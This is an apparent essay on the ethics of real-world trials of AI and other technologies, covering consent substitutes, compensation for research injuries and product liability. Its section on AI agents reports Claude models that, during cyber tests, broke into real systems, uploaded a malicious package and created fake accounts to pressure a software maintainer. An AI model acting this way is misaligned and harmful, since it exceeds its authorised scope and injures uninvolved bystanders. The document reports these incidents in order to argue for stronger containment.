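Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They argued that treating avoidance as suspicious undermined any claim that people had consented. They could confirm only eight of the system's 42 matches as correct. People therefore risked being wrongly matched and stopped if they walked past the cameras, and could also be stopped for avoiding them.

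Some police technology could automatically flag people for trying to avoid it. Mollen describes a project in a Rotterdam neighbourhood that analysed video for people whose movements differed from the usual pattern. Such software might flag a resident who took an odd route to stay out of view.

Police could give people a real way to avoid the cameras by signposting a second route of about the same length, putting the signs well outside the cameras' range, and forbidding officers to stop anyone for using it. They could also measure accuracy on volunteers in a closed venue first. The EU AI Act's law-enforcement exception bans any negative effect on the people tested, but it does not apply in London.

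### AI agents that reached outside their tests

Developers also test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, normally in simulated networks where nobody can be hurt. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. The company said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

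The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test that July, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

The owners of these systems were bystanders who had not asked to use the model and could have avoided all such tests only by taking their systems offline. They should be easier to identify than pedestrians, because testers can record every outside system that a model contacts. Bystanders are harder to identify when a model leaves something behind. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it.

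Each of these organisations needs prompt notice from the testers and an offer to pay for checking and repairing its systems. A published account helps other laboratories avoid the same mistake, but to secure its network, an affected organisation needs the testers to tell it directly and quickly what the model reached and changed, and to give it the relevant logs. Testers may still owe compensation after a finding of no harm. A volunteer may have lost a weekend to dealing with fake accounts, for example, and the testers can more easily calculate the value of that time than the volunteer can sue for it.

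Telling the model to be careful is a poor safeguard. When the institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Testers should cut the model's connection to the outside world, either physically or with software that the model cannot change. If a test needs the real internet, they can get permission from the owners of a few systems and block access to the rest.

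### Research on patients who cannot be asked

Emergency medicine has the most developed rules for research on people who cannot be asked for consent. Doctors cannot get consent from a patient whose heart has stopped, and they cannot ask in advance because they don't know who in the city will collapse next month. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created "a narrow exception" for such cases. The current text is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*.

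Suppose researchers want to test an AI device that advises ambulance crews on treating cardiac arrest. With the agreement of a doctor who is not involved in the study, a review board must find that:

- the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study is necessary to find out what works;
- the patients' condition prevents them from consenting, treatment must start before the researchers could get consent from a legal representative, and there is no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance;
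- earlier studies suggest that the device could directly benefit these patients, and its risks are reasonable given what is known about their condition and the alternatives;
- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the exception.

The researchers must still look for someone to ask. They must work out how long treatment could still help after the collapse, and commit to trying to reach the patient's legal representative within that time. If they can't find one, they must try to reach another family member and ask whether that person objects.

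Other safeguards replace the missing consent. Before the study, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and publicly disclose the study's plans, risks and expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data. Afterwards, the researchers publish the results and describe who was in the study. The board must also make sure that each patient, or a representative or relative, is told about the study as early as feasible and can end the patient's participation without penalty. If the patient dies before the researchers reach anyone, the researchers must still tell the family if possible. The Korean patients whose hospitals tested DeepCARS were not given a comparable promise that they would be told.

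The regulation also makes it harder for sponsors to shop around for a lenient board. If a board refuses a study because the study does not meet the criteria or raises other ethical concerns, the sponsor must promptly tell the FDA and any other board asked to review the same or a substantially equivalent study.

A road test could not qualify for this exception. Pedestrians are conscious, most are not in danger before the car arrives, and the test does not treat any medical condition they have. The exception exists because the research might help the people who cannot consent, so a company cannot use it merely because bystanders are hard to identify.

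But most of the procedures would also work outside emergencies. California could require a company to consult road crews and residents before it starts driverless tests in their area, and to publish what it learned afterwards. An independent committee could examine the company's data during the test, instead of leaving the DMV to act on reports and viral videos. It would be harder to require the company to tell each person afterwards, because it does not know whom its cars passed, whereas an ambulance service knows whom it treated.

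### Van de Poel's conditions

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) offers a more general replacement for individual consent. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have not operated it enough to assess its benefits and risks from experience. He uses codes for research on people to derive 16 conditions for introducing such a technology.

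| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first; monitor the experiment while protecting privacy; be able and willing to change or stop it; contain the risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid getting locked in to the technology; do not undermine resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment |
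| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people exposed; get approval from democratically legitimised bodies; let the people exposed influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Leave out vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

Van de Poel does not insist on individual consent because the people affected may be impossible to identify, and because requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however much others stood to gain. People also cannot give properly informed consent to risks that are still unknown. He replaces individual consent with collective approval, and adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice so that a majority cannot sacrifice a few people for its own benefit.

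Van de Poel's framework requires only a reasonable expectation of social benefit. It does not require anyone to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, because he thinks the risks of a new technology are too uncertain to weigh. This standard reflects the limits of what people can know, but it is easy to meet, since any developer of driverless cars can point to the people whom human drivers kill.

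Coupling also creates a problem for the condition on withdrawal, which hardly any trial on a public street can meet. Treating every condition as essential would rule out almost all such trials, but the framework would protect nobody if organisers could drop any condition they found inconvenient. Van de Poel presents the list as a first attempt. One way to improve it would be to make the other conditions stricter when people cannot leave, for example by requiring lower risk and a firm promise of compensation.

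### How well do the substitutes work?

*Public notice* is the cheapest substitute, but it gives people a choice only if they see it in time and have somewhere else to go. The London posters did little for a man who could not avoid the cameras without attracting police attention. Notice still helps people who cannot avoid a trial to connect an injury with it. For example, someone who knows that a company is testing cars on their street knows whom to ask about damage to their bicycle.

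*Community consultation* can reveal problems that the organisers missed. A road crew knows how often closures move during the night and which cones blow over. The emergency research rules require consultation but not the community's agreement, so a board could hear strong objections and approve the study anyway. The community can also be hard to define. A freeway has commuters, road crews and people living beside it, who may want different things.

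*Democratic authorisation* justifies a trial better than a company's own judgement does. California's legislature passed its law on driverless cars in 2012, and the DMV adopted the 2026 rules after a long public comment process. Mollen discusses a theory on which people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used. Maheshwari and Nyholm apply it to people who live near test cars. On this view, a permit that officials can withdraw protects bystanders because it checks the company's power, which a company's promise to be careful does not do.

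The approval can still be disputed. The Teamsters (2026), a union whose members' jobs are threatened by driverless trucks, sued over the new rules for heavy vehicles. The union cited a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. It also had a promise from Xavier Becerra, a candidate for governor, to reverse the rules. The union chose this evidence and has an interest in the outcome, but a democratic government can make rules that most voters do not want. People's ability to sue and vote is part of what makes the approval democratic.

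Sometimes those running a trial only assume that it is authorised. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) quotes Amnesty International's complaint that Dutch police were running predictive-policing experiments on the assumption that existing law regulated the experiments sufficiently. A general power to prevent crime is weak evidence that anyone elected has considered a particular experiment. A majority may also accept a trial whose risks fall on other people, such as residents of a neighbourhood with many police cameras.

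Containment protects even people who never hear of the trial, so it is the most important substitute for consent in trials of AI agents. But an organiser may not know that containment has failed. Anthropic's testers, for example, mistakenly thought their models were in a simulation.

*Gradual scaling* limits how many people a fault can hurt before someone finds it. It is less good at showing that rare faults are absent. Suppose a car seriously injures someone once every million miles on average. It has about a 95% chance of finishing a 50,000-mile test phase without seriously injuring anyone. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million miles, a company would need about 3 million miles without a serious injury. California therefore has good reason to collect reports of hard braking and system failures, which happen more often than injuries and so reveal more in a short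 test.

Mileage is also weak evidence of safety in conditions the cars rarely encounter. The California State Assembly credits Waymo with 61.5 million miles since 2023, yet Waymo's cars still drove into closed construction zones. A developer should therefore expand a trial by type of situation as well as by distance, with a separate stage for closures or night work before removing the safety driver.

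### Don't all new technologies do this?

Defenders of lighter rules can object that nobody consults bystanders about other new technologies. Carmakers sell heavier and faster models without consulting pedestrians. Learner drivers are more dangerous than experienced ones, yet they practise on public roads without notices to warn the public. These defenders can ask why a test car needs a substitute for consent when new car models and learner drivers do not.

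Van de Poel accepts part of this objection. He thinks introducing any new technology is in effect a social experiment, because some consequences appear only once people use it. But he concludes that society should run the experiment deliberately and responsibly, not that bystanders need no protection.

The usual reply is that a company can plan, monitor and stop a trial. Because it chooses the street and the date, it can start somewhere quiet and tell the people who live there. If it already records what its cars do, it can use the records to help someone it has injured. It can also stop the trial when something goes wrong. These facts make it hard for the company to say that protecting pedestrians is impractical, though they don't show that it needs each pedestrian's consent.

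Learner drivers are a weaker comparison for robot taxi trials than they seem. Society has more than a century of experience with learners, and most of the people they put at risk once put others at risk in the same way, whereas few pedestrians will ever test a fleet of robot taxis.

However, if a company has these duties during a trial but not after a release, it has a reason to call its trial a release. Van de Poel's definition avoids this problem because it depends on how much experience people have with a technology, whatever its legal status. Waymo had a commercial permit in November 2026, but it had carried passengers on California's freeways for only about a year, so by this definition the service was still experimental for the crews on Route 101.

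## Who pays when a research participant is injured?

One of van de Poel's conditions is that organisers should reverse any harm they cause or, if that is impossible, compensate for it. Medical research has the most detailed rules for doing this, and they matter most when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose a patient in a drug trial suffers liver damage from a reaction nobody could have foreseen, even though the doctors followed the approved plan. A negligence claim would probably fail, so the patient would bear the loss unless the sponsor pays without proof of fault.

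### What the international codes require

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main international code for medical researchers, requires "appropriate compensation and treatment" for participants harmed by research. Researchers must describe the arrangements in the trial's protocol and explain them to people before asking for consent. The Declaration does not specify who should pay or whether the injured person has to prove fault.

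The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) covers research injuries in Guideline 14 of its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016). It requires sponsors and researchers to provide injured participants with free treatment, and compensation for lost wages where appropriate, "regardless of fault". This applies to psychological and social harm as well as physical harm. If a participant dies, their dependants are entitled to compensation. The sponsor must agree to all this before the research begins and look for insurance to cover it, and an ethics committee must check that the arrangements are adequate. Researchers may not ask anyone to waive these rights.

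CIOMS expects sponsors to pay only for harm that would not have happened if the person had stayed out of the research. The harm must also differ in kind or magnitude from what the person could reasonably have expected in ordinary care. The patient with liver damage would qualify if neither the disease nor the usual treatment harms the liver, but a patient whose cancer grew at its usual rate would not.

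### How national laws differ

These codes are not laws, and countries have turned them into law in different ways. Article 76 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) requires each EU member state to have a system that compensates participants for any damage resulting from a drug trial. The system can be insurance, a guarantee or a similar arrangement suited to the nature and extent of the risk, and sponsors and investigators must use it. EU law imposes the same duty on those who run clinical investigations of medical devices. Neither law specifies whether participants must prove fault, so that depends on the country.

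In the EU, sponsors of "low-intervention" drug trials, which add little risk to normal treatment, don't need extra cover if an existing compensation system would already pay for any possible damage. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exemption to a new category of "minimal" intervention trials, as a Council of the EU working document shows. Sidley did not expect final adoption before the end of 2026 (*Global Life Sciences Update*, 2025).

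Under guidelines published by the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, companies pay for injuries caused by a trial medicine without requiring proof of negligence, but they make no legal commitment to do so. India has gone furthest in making compensation compulsory, with a law that requires sponsors to pay and a formula for the amount.

US federal rules require at most that investigators disclose whether any compensation is available for injuries. The legal article *Moral Gridlock* (2013) describes the regulations as failing by their own standard, because they are meant to protect research subjects from harm but don't require the investigator or the sponsor to treat or compensate those who are injured.

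### The American commission of 2011

In August 2011 a subcommittee of President Obama's bioethics commission urged the United States to create a system to compensate people harmed in research, according to KFF Health News' *Compensation System Urged For People Harmed During Scientific Research*. The subcommittee called the country an "outlier" because many others require sponsors and researchers to carry insurance or otherwise provide for injured volunteers.

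The full Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues was more cautious in its report that December, *Moral Science* (2011). Several earlier national commissions had recommended a compensation policy without success. According to the University of Virginia, this one chose not to repeat the recommendation. It asked the government to study how many people research injures each year, what compensating them would cost and how best to set up a system.

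A country without a scheme will struggle to collect these figures, since people have little reason to report an injury when they can't claim anything. Wanting the data before designing a national scheme is reasonable, but the government could have started with a modest scheme and gathered the figures from its claims.

Federal agencies revised the Common Rule later that decade, but they still did not require anyone to pay. Many American universities and drug companies offer compensation voluntarily. Other participants may have to sue, which *Recovering from Research*, an article proposing a no-fault system, calls "morally indefensible". It identifies several groups that the courts systematically leave uncompensated, including people abroad in privately conducted research. That group matters for AI because American companies can easily test their models in other countries, as OpenAI did with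 Penda in Nairobi.

### A worked case from India

India's drug regulator, the CDSCO, publishes the formula that applies when a participant dies because of a drug trial:

Compensation = (B × F × R) ÷ 99.37

B is a base amount of 800,000 rupees. F falls with the participant's age, from 228.54 at 16 or under to 99.37 at 65 or over. R ranges from 0.5 to 4, depending on how ill the participant was when they joined.

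For a 45-year-old patient with a moderate-risk illness, the age factor is 169.44 and the risk factor is 2. If the patient dies from an adverse effect of the trial drug, the sponsor owes the family 800,000 × 169.44 × 2 ÷ 99.37, or about 2.73 million rupees. The table gives the result for other patients, rounded to the nearest thousand rupees.

| Condition on joining the trial | R | Death at 45 | Death at 65 or over |
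|---|---|---|---|
| Terminally ill, expected to live up to 6 months | 0.5 | 682,000 | 400,000 |
| High risk, expected to live 6 to 24 months | 1 | 1,364,000 | 800,000 |
| Moderate risk | 2 | 2,728,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Mild risk | 3 | 4,092,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Healthy volunteer | 4 | 5,456,000 | 3,200,000 |

A separate rule sets a flat 200,000 rupees for patients who had at least a 90% chance of dying within 30 days.

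If the 45-year-old survives with a permanent disability, the sponsor pays 90% of the death payment multiplied by the degree of disability. For a 40% disability, the sponsor would pay about 982,000 rupees. A patient who spends ten days in hospital and recovers fully would get twice the daily minimum wage of an unskilled worker in Delhi for each of those days. In every case the sponsor also pays for medical treatment.

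The formula ignores earnings, so a labourer's family receives as much as a banker's. A healthy volunteer's family receives eight times as much as the family of a terminally ill patient of the same age, probably because the volunteer had more years to lose. This difference means that harming the sickest participants costs the least. A court could instead assess each family's actual loss, which would be more accurate but slower and harder to predict.

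Speed is one of the system's main merits. Under the timetable in the Translational Health Science and Technology Institute's *Clinical Trials Compensation*, the investigator must report a serious event within 24 hours. If the trial caused it, the regulator must order payment within 90 days of receiving the report, and the sponsor then has 30 days to pay. A family should have the money in about four months. A sponsor who fails to pay can lose permission for the trial and for future ones.

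India also has a sensible rule for injuries whose cause is uncertain. The sponsor must provide free treatment for as long as the patient needs it, or until someone establishes that the trial did not cause the injury, so the sponsor pays while experts are still investigating.

### How clinical trial insurance works

The sponsor normally buys insurance before the trial starts, and in Germany an ethics committee has to approve it. According to the German Insurance Association (GDV)'s *Comment on the Revision of EU Pharmaceutical Regulation*, the insurer compensates participants for damage caused by the study even when nobody is legally liable for it. Participants can also claim directly from the insurer, so they don't have to sue the hospital that is treating them or worry about whether a start-up can pay.

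GDV places this cover somewhere between accident insurance and liability insurance. A clinician's malpractice policy is ordinary liability insurance, which pays when the clinician is legally responsible, usually because of negligence. It should cover a patient's claim if a doctor in a trial injects ten times the planned dose, but only the trial policy will help if the patient has an unforeseeable reaction to the right dose. CIOMS lets a sponsor agree that researchers will rely on their own insurance for negligence or for breaking the protocol, but the sponsor still has to arrange cover for injuries that are nobody's fault.

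An insurance policy also has limits, and three of them deserve attention in an AI trial.

The first is the maximum sum, which all the participants may have to share, so a policy that is generous for one injured person can be inadequate for fifty. A faulty software update can reach every hospital in a trial on the same morning and cause many similar injuries before anyone notices.

The second is time. Some policies cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, whenever the person claims. Others cover only claims made before a deadline. Suppose an AI tool misses a small tumour on a scan, and the patient's doctor finds it two years after the trial ends. Under the second kind of policy, the patient could have a good claim but be too late to make it. Sponsors of diagnostic trials therefore need a long reporting period.

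The third is exclusions. GDV notes that many commercial liability policies in Germany exclude genetic engineering because insurers find the risk hard to assess. The same reasoning applies to a new AI system, whose failures are also hard to predict from past claims. A hospital could discover after an accident that its liability insurer excludes AI and that its trial policy covers only the drug or device named in the protocol. Before the trial starts, it should get written confirmation that its insurers will cover injuries caused by the software's advice, including advice from versions the developer introduces during the trial.

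### Should sponsors pay when nobody is at fault?

The main argument for no-fault compensation is fairness. Participants take a risk so that other people can get better treatments and the sponsor can have a product to sell. If they are injured, it seems wrong for them to bear the cost alone.

Participants can accept the risks of a trial without agreeing to pay for the consequences, so their consent alone doesn't justify a sponsor's refusal to compensate them. A volunteer firefighter, for example, accepts the danger of getting burned and can still expect the fire service to pay for treatment. When a review board has waived consent, patients haven't accepted the risks at all, so anyone who defends waivers for AI trials has a particular reason to support compensation.

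CIOMS also makes a practical argument about trust, that people may refuse to take part in research if they know nobody will look after them when they get hurt. This is plausible, though CIOMS presents it as a possibility, not a measured effect. The argument applies less directly to secret product tests, which nobody can refuse, but users may well leave if they learn that a company harmed people in a test and paid them nothing.

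Compensation also gives sponsors a financial reason to make trials safer. GDV points out that insurance does not prevent damage, and a sponsor whose insurer pays every claim may care little about preventing the next one. Sponsors keep the incentive if insurers charge more for dangerous trials or make the sponsor pay the first part of each claim.

Cost is the most common objection. The European Commission (2012) found that insurance fees for industry sponsors had risen by 800% since the EU's 2001 directive on clinical trials. An increase that large could matter a great deal to a small university team. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether insurance had become a large part of the cost of a trial, or how much of the money reached injured people. The increase is a better reason to look for cheaper arrangements, such as a fund shared by many universities, than to leave participants without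 cover.

Proving that the trial caused the injury is a harder problem, and it remains even when nobody has to prove fault. Many participants are already ill, and some would have got worse without the trial. GDV insists that an injury does not qualify for compensation just because it happened during a trial. Sponsors cannot reasonably pay for every heart attack in a trial of 70,000 hospital patients. In India, the regulator decides the cause, with an expert committee in cases of death, so that families do not have to hire their own experts to argue against the sponsor's.

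Health insurance can pay for an injured participant's treatment, but it doesn't usually replace a year's lost wages or support a dead participant's children. Critics can object that treatment is already covered, which is partly true in a country with free public healthcare and explains why the EU relaxes its requirements for some low-intervention trials. But if the public system pays for the treatment, taxpayers are covering part of the cost of a company's experiment. A sensible scheme could treat participants through their normal healthcare and bill the sponsor, which avoids paying twice for the same treatment.

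These objections justify limits on what sponsors pay, but not the American position, which lets a sponsor pay nothing as long as it discloses this on the consent form.

### Which parts carry over to AI trials?

The rules are easiest to apply when an AI system is legally a medical device, a category that can include software (European Commission, 2025). A company running a clinical investigation of such software in the EU needs injury cover for its subjects, just as it would for a new pacemaker.

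The usual tests of causation suit a drug that poisons someone better than software that fails to detect a problem. For example, a patient on a Korean ward might have a cardiac arrest after DeepCARS gives a low score. Doctors expect some ward patients to have cardiac arrests, so under the CIOMS test the harm might not differ "in kind or magnitude" from the harms of ordinary care. CIOMS also limits compensation to harm from interventions performed solely for research, whereas DeepCARS is partly used to care for patients.

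One of India's rules would work better here, although it was written for drugs. It counts an injury as trial-related if the product failed to work and the protocol kept the patient from getting available standard care. For DeepCARS, standard care would include the old early warning score. Hospitals often record the vital signs needed to calculate that score, so investigators could check afterwards whether it would have raised an alarm when the new software did not. If so, the patient has a good case for compensation without having to show that anyone was careless.

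When an advice tool is not regulated as a medical device, compensation for injured participants depends more on ethics committees. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, but a committee following CIOMS guidelines would still have to ask how the sponsor planned to treat and compensate injured patients. In India, the drug-trial formula does not automatically apply to such tools. *Ethical Guidance for Non-Regulatory Clinical Trials*, a draft from the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), covers trials that fall outside drug licensing, including trials of diagnostic tools and other technologies. Under the draft, the ethics committee would set the amount of compensation, with the statutory formula as the maximum.

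The draft guidance provides for compensation only when a trial carries more than minimal risk. In other trials, investigators would owe injured participants free treatment but no payment, and would not need insurance. This is a poor rule for AI trials. Review boards often waive consent because they have found the risk to be minimal. If that finding is wrong, patients could be injured in a trial they never agreed to join and receive no compensation. Insuring a trial that really has minimal risk should also be cheap, because there will be few claims. If an insurer wants a high premium, the board should ask why before it accepts that the risk is minimal.

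#### Psychological harm

The CIOMS guidelines cover psychological harm, which is the most likely kind in a trial of a companion chatbot. India's formula would offer little for it, because payments depend on death, permanent disability, days in hospital or lost wages. A student who becomes severely anxious after using a chatbot for a month but never goes to hospital might receive almost nothing.

Free treatment is more useful in such cases because nobody has to put a price on the student's distress before paying for a therapist. Researchers could promise every participant a fixed number of counselling sessions on request, during the study and for some months afterwards. A few people would use sessions for problems that the chatbot did not cause, but that would probably cost less than investigating each request.

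#### Lost money and lost privacy

The medical model is poorly suited to financial loss. According to GDV, commercial liability insurance in Germany covers personal injury, property damage and the financial loss that results from them. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects has lost money without any injury or property damage. The company's liability policy might not cover that loss, and a clinical trial policy would not apply.

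ICMR's *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023) are broader than most medical codes. They recommend that developers assess psychological, social, economic and legal harm, and that those responsible for harm from AI be liable to compensate users. They do not set amounts or require insurance, and they apply only to health.

India's published table of payments may be the most useful model for these harms, though its amounts are not useful here. The harm from a leaked medical conversation is hard to prove, and few people would go to court over it. A sponsor could announce before the trial that it will pay a fixed sum to anyone whose records it exposes, and a larger sum if the records reach an employer. In a trial of a system that decides benefit claims, the sponsor could promise to pay any arrears immediately, plus a fixed amount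 for each week of delay. People with larger losses should keep the right to sue for the rest.

#### People who are not participants

The duty under EU law to arrange compensation covers only trial participants. In 2023 the European Commission proposed extending it, for drug trials, to damage to third parties or the environment. German insurers objected that no-fault cover with a direct claim on the insurer works only for a known group of people, and that third parties' claims could use up money meant for participants. They also knew of no case in which a clinical trial had harmed a third party.

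The last argument is reasonable for drugs but fails for road tests, since an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The worry about using up participants' money is a good reason to insure outsiders separately. If the EU went ahead, GDV wanted sponsors to be able to rely on three separate policies covering participants, third parties and the environment. The sponsor of a driverless-car trial could buy one policy for passengers and another for everyone else on the road. Insurers may be unable to list the second group in advance, but they already insure ordinary drivers against injuring strangers.

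### Payment for taking part

Under CIOMS Guideline 13, payment for taking part covers participants' time and inconvenience, not the risk they accept, so a study should not pay more because it is more dangerous. To guard against undue influence, an ethics committee has to consider whom the researchers will recruit, since $500 means more to an unemployed person than to a well-paid one.

CIOMS also tells researchers to pay people who leave early in proportion to what they have done, and not to withhold most of the money to keep unwilling participants in a study. The OpenAI–MIT trial offered $100 for finishing 28 days of chatbot use. If it paid nothing to people who left after two weeks, it did not meet the CIOMS standard. Paying $25 a week would have given participants less reason to keep using a chatbot that was upsetting them.

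Users in live product tests usually receive no payment, because they were never recruited and paying them would reveal the test. They are also using the product as they would have anyway, so on CIOMS's reasoning a company owes them nothing for their time if both versions work equally well. Free access to a service, which companies sometimes describe as something users get in return, also goes to users outside the test.

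The case for payment is stronger when a test takes up people's time. A programmer who spends an afternoon fixing an experimental coding assistant's mistakes has done unpaid testing work for its developer. Volunteers who agree to try early versions and report faults do this work deliberately, and a company that can pay professional testers can afford to pay them too.

Whether a company paid someone to take part in a test does not change what it owes them if the test injures them. Participation payments do not cover risk, so a paid volunteer has not already been compensated for an injury, and an unpaid user keeps any claim to compensation.

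## Who bears the loss when an AI system on trial errs?

Outside medicine, few organisations that run AI trials promise to pay for injuries. Someone harmed in a trial must usually claim under ordinary law, and bears the loss if no claim succeeds.

### Following one loss

Suppose a developer gives a clinic a free three-month trial of an AI tool that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The tool misses one, the doctor signs the prescription, and the patient spends two weeks in hospital. Lost wages and other costs come to €40,000.

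The patient could claim for *negligence* against anyone whose lack of reasonable care caused the injury. The doctor was negligent if a competent doctor would have spotted the problem without the tool. The clinic is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and may have been negligent itself, for example if it dropped its pharmacist's checks when it introduced the tool. The developer may have been negligent if it ignored similar errors in earlier tests.

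*Product liability* is usually strict, so the patient must prove that the tool was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. This claim is mainly against the developer.

The patient has little recourse against the developer under contract law, because the developer's agreement is with the clinic. But that agreement can determine whether the clinic or the developer ends up paying. The developer may have promised to reimburse the clinic for patients' claims, or it may have capped its own liability at the fees the clinic paid, which would be zero in a free trial.

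Insurers pay on behalf of whoever is liable. The doctor's malpractice insurer could therefore pay for a software fault because the doctor is the easiest person to blame. If the doctor acted reasonably and a court finds that the tool met the legal standard for safety, the patient probably has no claim and bears the €40,000 loss.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Professional operators rarely pay compensation claims themselves, but they can suffer in other ways. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, with a safety operator at the wheel, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

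Just Auto reported from the preliminary findings that the car's sensors first registered Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph, and that Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds that the software could not consistently classify her as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely.

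The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was responsible for intervening. Police concluded that she had been watching a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and listed Herzberg's impairment and where she crossed as contributing factors, according to METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019).

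Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. A year later, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

So Uber paid, and Vasquez, the operator, got the criminal record. The law helps explain this, since a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while an employer can owe damages for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong. But Uber had designed a test that depended on one person staying alert while doing almost nothing, and it had switched off a backup. Convicting Vasquez gave other companies little reason to design their tests differently.

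The quick settlement was good for the family, but it meant no court decided whether Uber had been negligent or whether its experimental software was a defective product. A quick settlement also requires a defendant that can afford one.

The NTSB wanted federal regulators to require companies to submit safety plans before testing on public roads, according to ISHN. Such plans could help prevent crashes but wouldn't compensate the victims. California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles requires a company to show, before testing, that it can cover $5 million in damages through insurance, a surety bond or its own resources. This protects people who have never heard of the company, even if it is a start-up. But $5 million might not cover the damages if a test car hit a group of people at a bus stop, and US prices have risen by more than 40% since 2012.

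### Does EU product liability cover a system on trial?

The EU is replacing its 1985 product liability rules. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

Under the new rules, software is a product however a company supplies it, so a chatbot that runs in a web browser counts. The company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Anyone injured by a defective product, including a bystander, can claim compensation, and terms of service cannot exclude or cap the liability.

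The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, so a programmer whose experimental coding assistant deletes a client's files would have no claim. A job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects would also have no claim, because purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive.

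It is less certain whether a system still on trial has been "placed on the market" or "put into service". Under the AI Act, compliant real-world tests count as neither, but only "within the meaning of this Regulation", according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. The EU's product liability directive has its own definitions. Under these, a company places a product on the market when it first supplies it for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It puts a product into service when someone first uses it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity before any such supply.

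On these definitions, the clinic's free trial looks covered, because the developer supplied the tool for use on real patients. The developer of a test car hasn't supplied it to anyone, but it is using the car commercially, and the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes companies that make a product for their own use. An older case, *Veedfald* (2001), supports this reading. The EU's Court of Justice held that a Danish hospital authority could not escape liability for a defective medical fluid on the grounds that it had made the fluid for its own hospitals and never sold it.

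A developer could reply that a prototype is still in development and that commercial use starts when customers begin to rely on it. This argument is stronger for a test on volunteers in the developer's own laboratory than for one in a working clinic. Purely academic trials may also fall outside the directive because they are not commercial. Courts have not yet ruled on these questions, and the AI Act's liability clause leaves them to other laws.

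There is little doubt about who is liable in A/B tests of a chatbot that people already use. The product is on the market, so its maker remains liable for defects it introduces through updates. If an update changes the product substantially and makes it more dangerous, the directive treats the result as a new product. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules because of such an update in 2027.

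#### What counts as a defect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Calling a system a "beta" or listing its possible errors therefore does not make it safe enough, and a warning label does not lower the expectations of a pedestrian who never saw it.

For products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms, a court must consider whether the product failed to do its job. This category includes the clinic's prescription checker and would include a tool like DeepCARS, the cardiac-arrest predictor, in a European hospital. This helps patients who were injured because the system failed to raise an alarm. But a better version does not by itself prove that the older one was defective, so a user who received the worse-performing version in an A/B test cannot rely on the result alone.

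Developers escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal in field trials, because their purpose is to find faults that laboratory tests miss, and a developer can argue that the first victims suffered from an undiscoverable one. However, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the developer knew, so a company that never ran an available safety test could not use the defence for a fault that the test would have found. The defence also weakens as the trial produces results, because the directive covers the whole period in which the developer controls the product.

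This defence makes the people from whom the developer learns bear the losses that occur as it learns. Member states can remove it for specific categories of product if removal is proportionate and serves the public interest. A country that wants to encourage field trials and still compensate the people they harm could start by removing the defence for AI systems on trial.

### Claims based on fault, and American sandboxes

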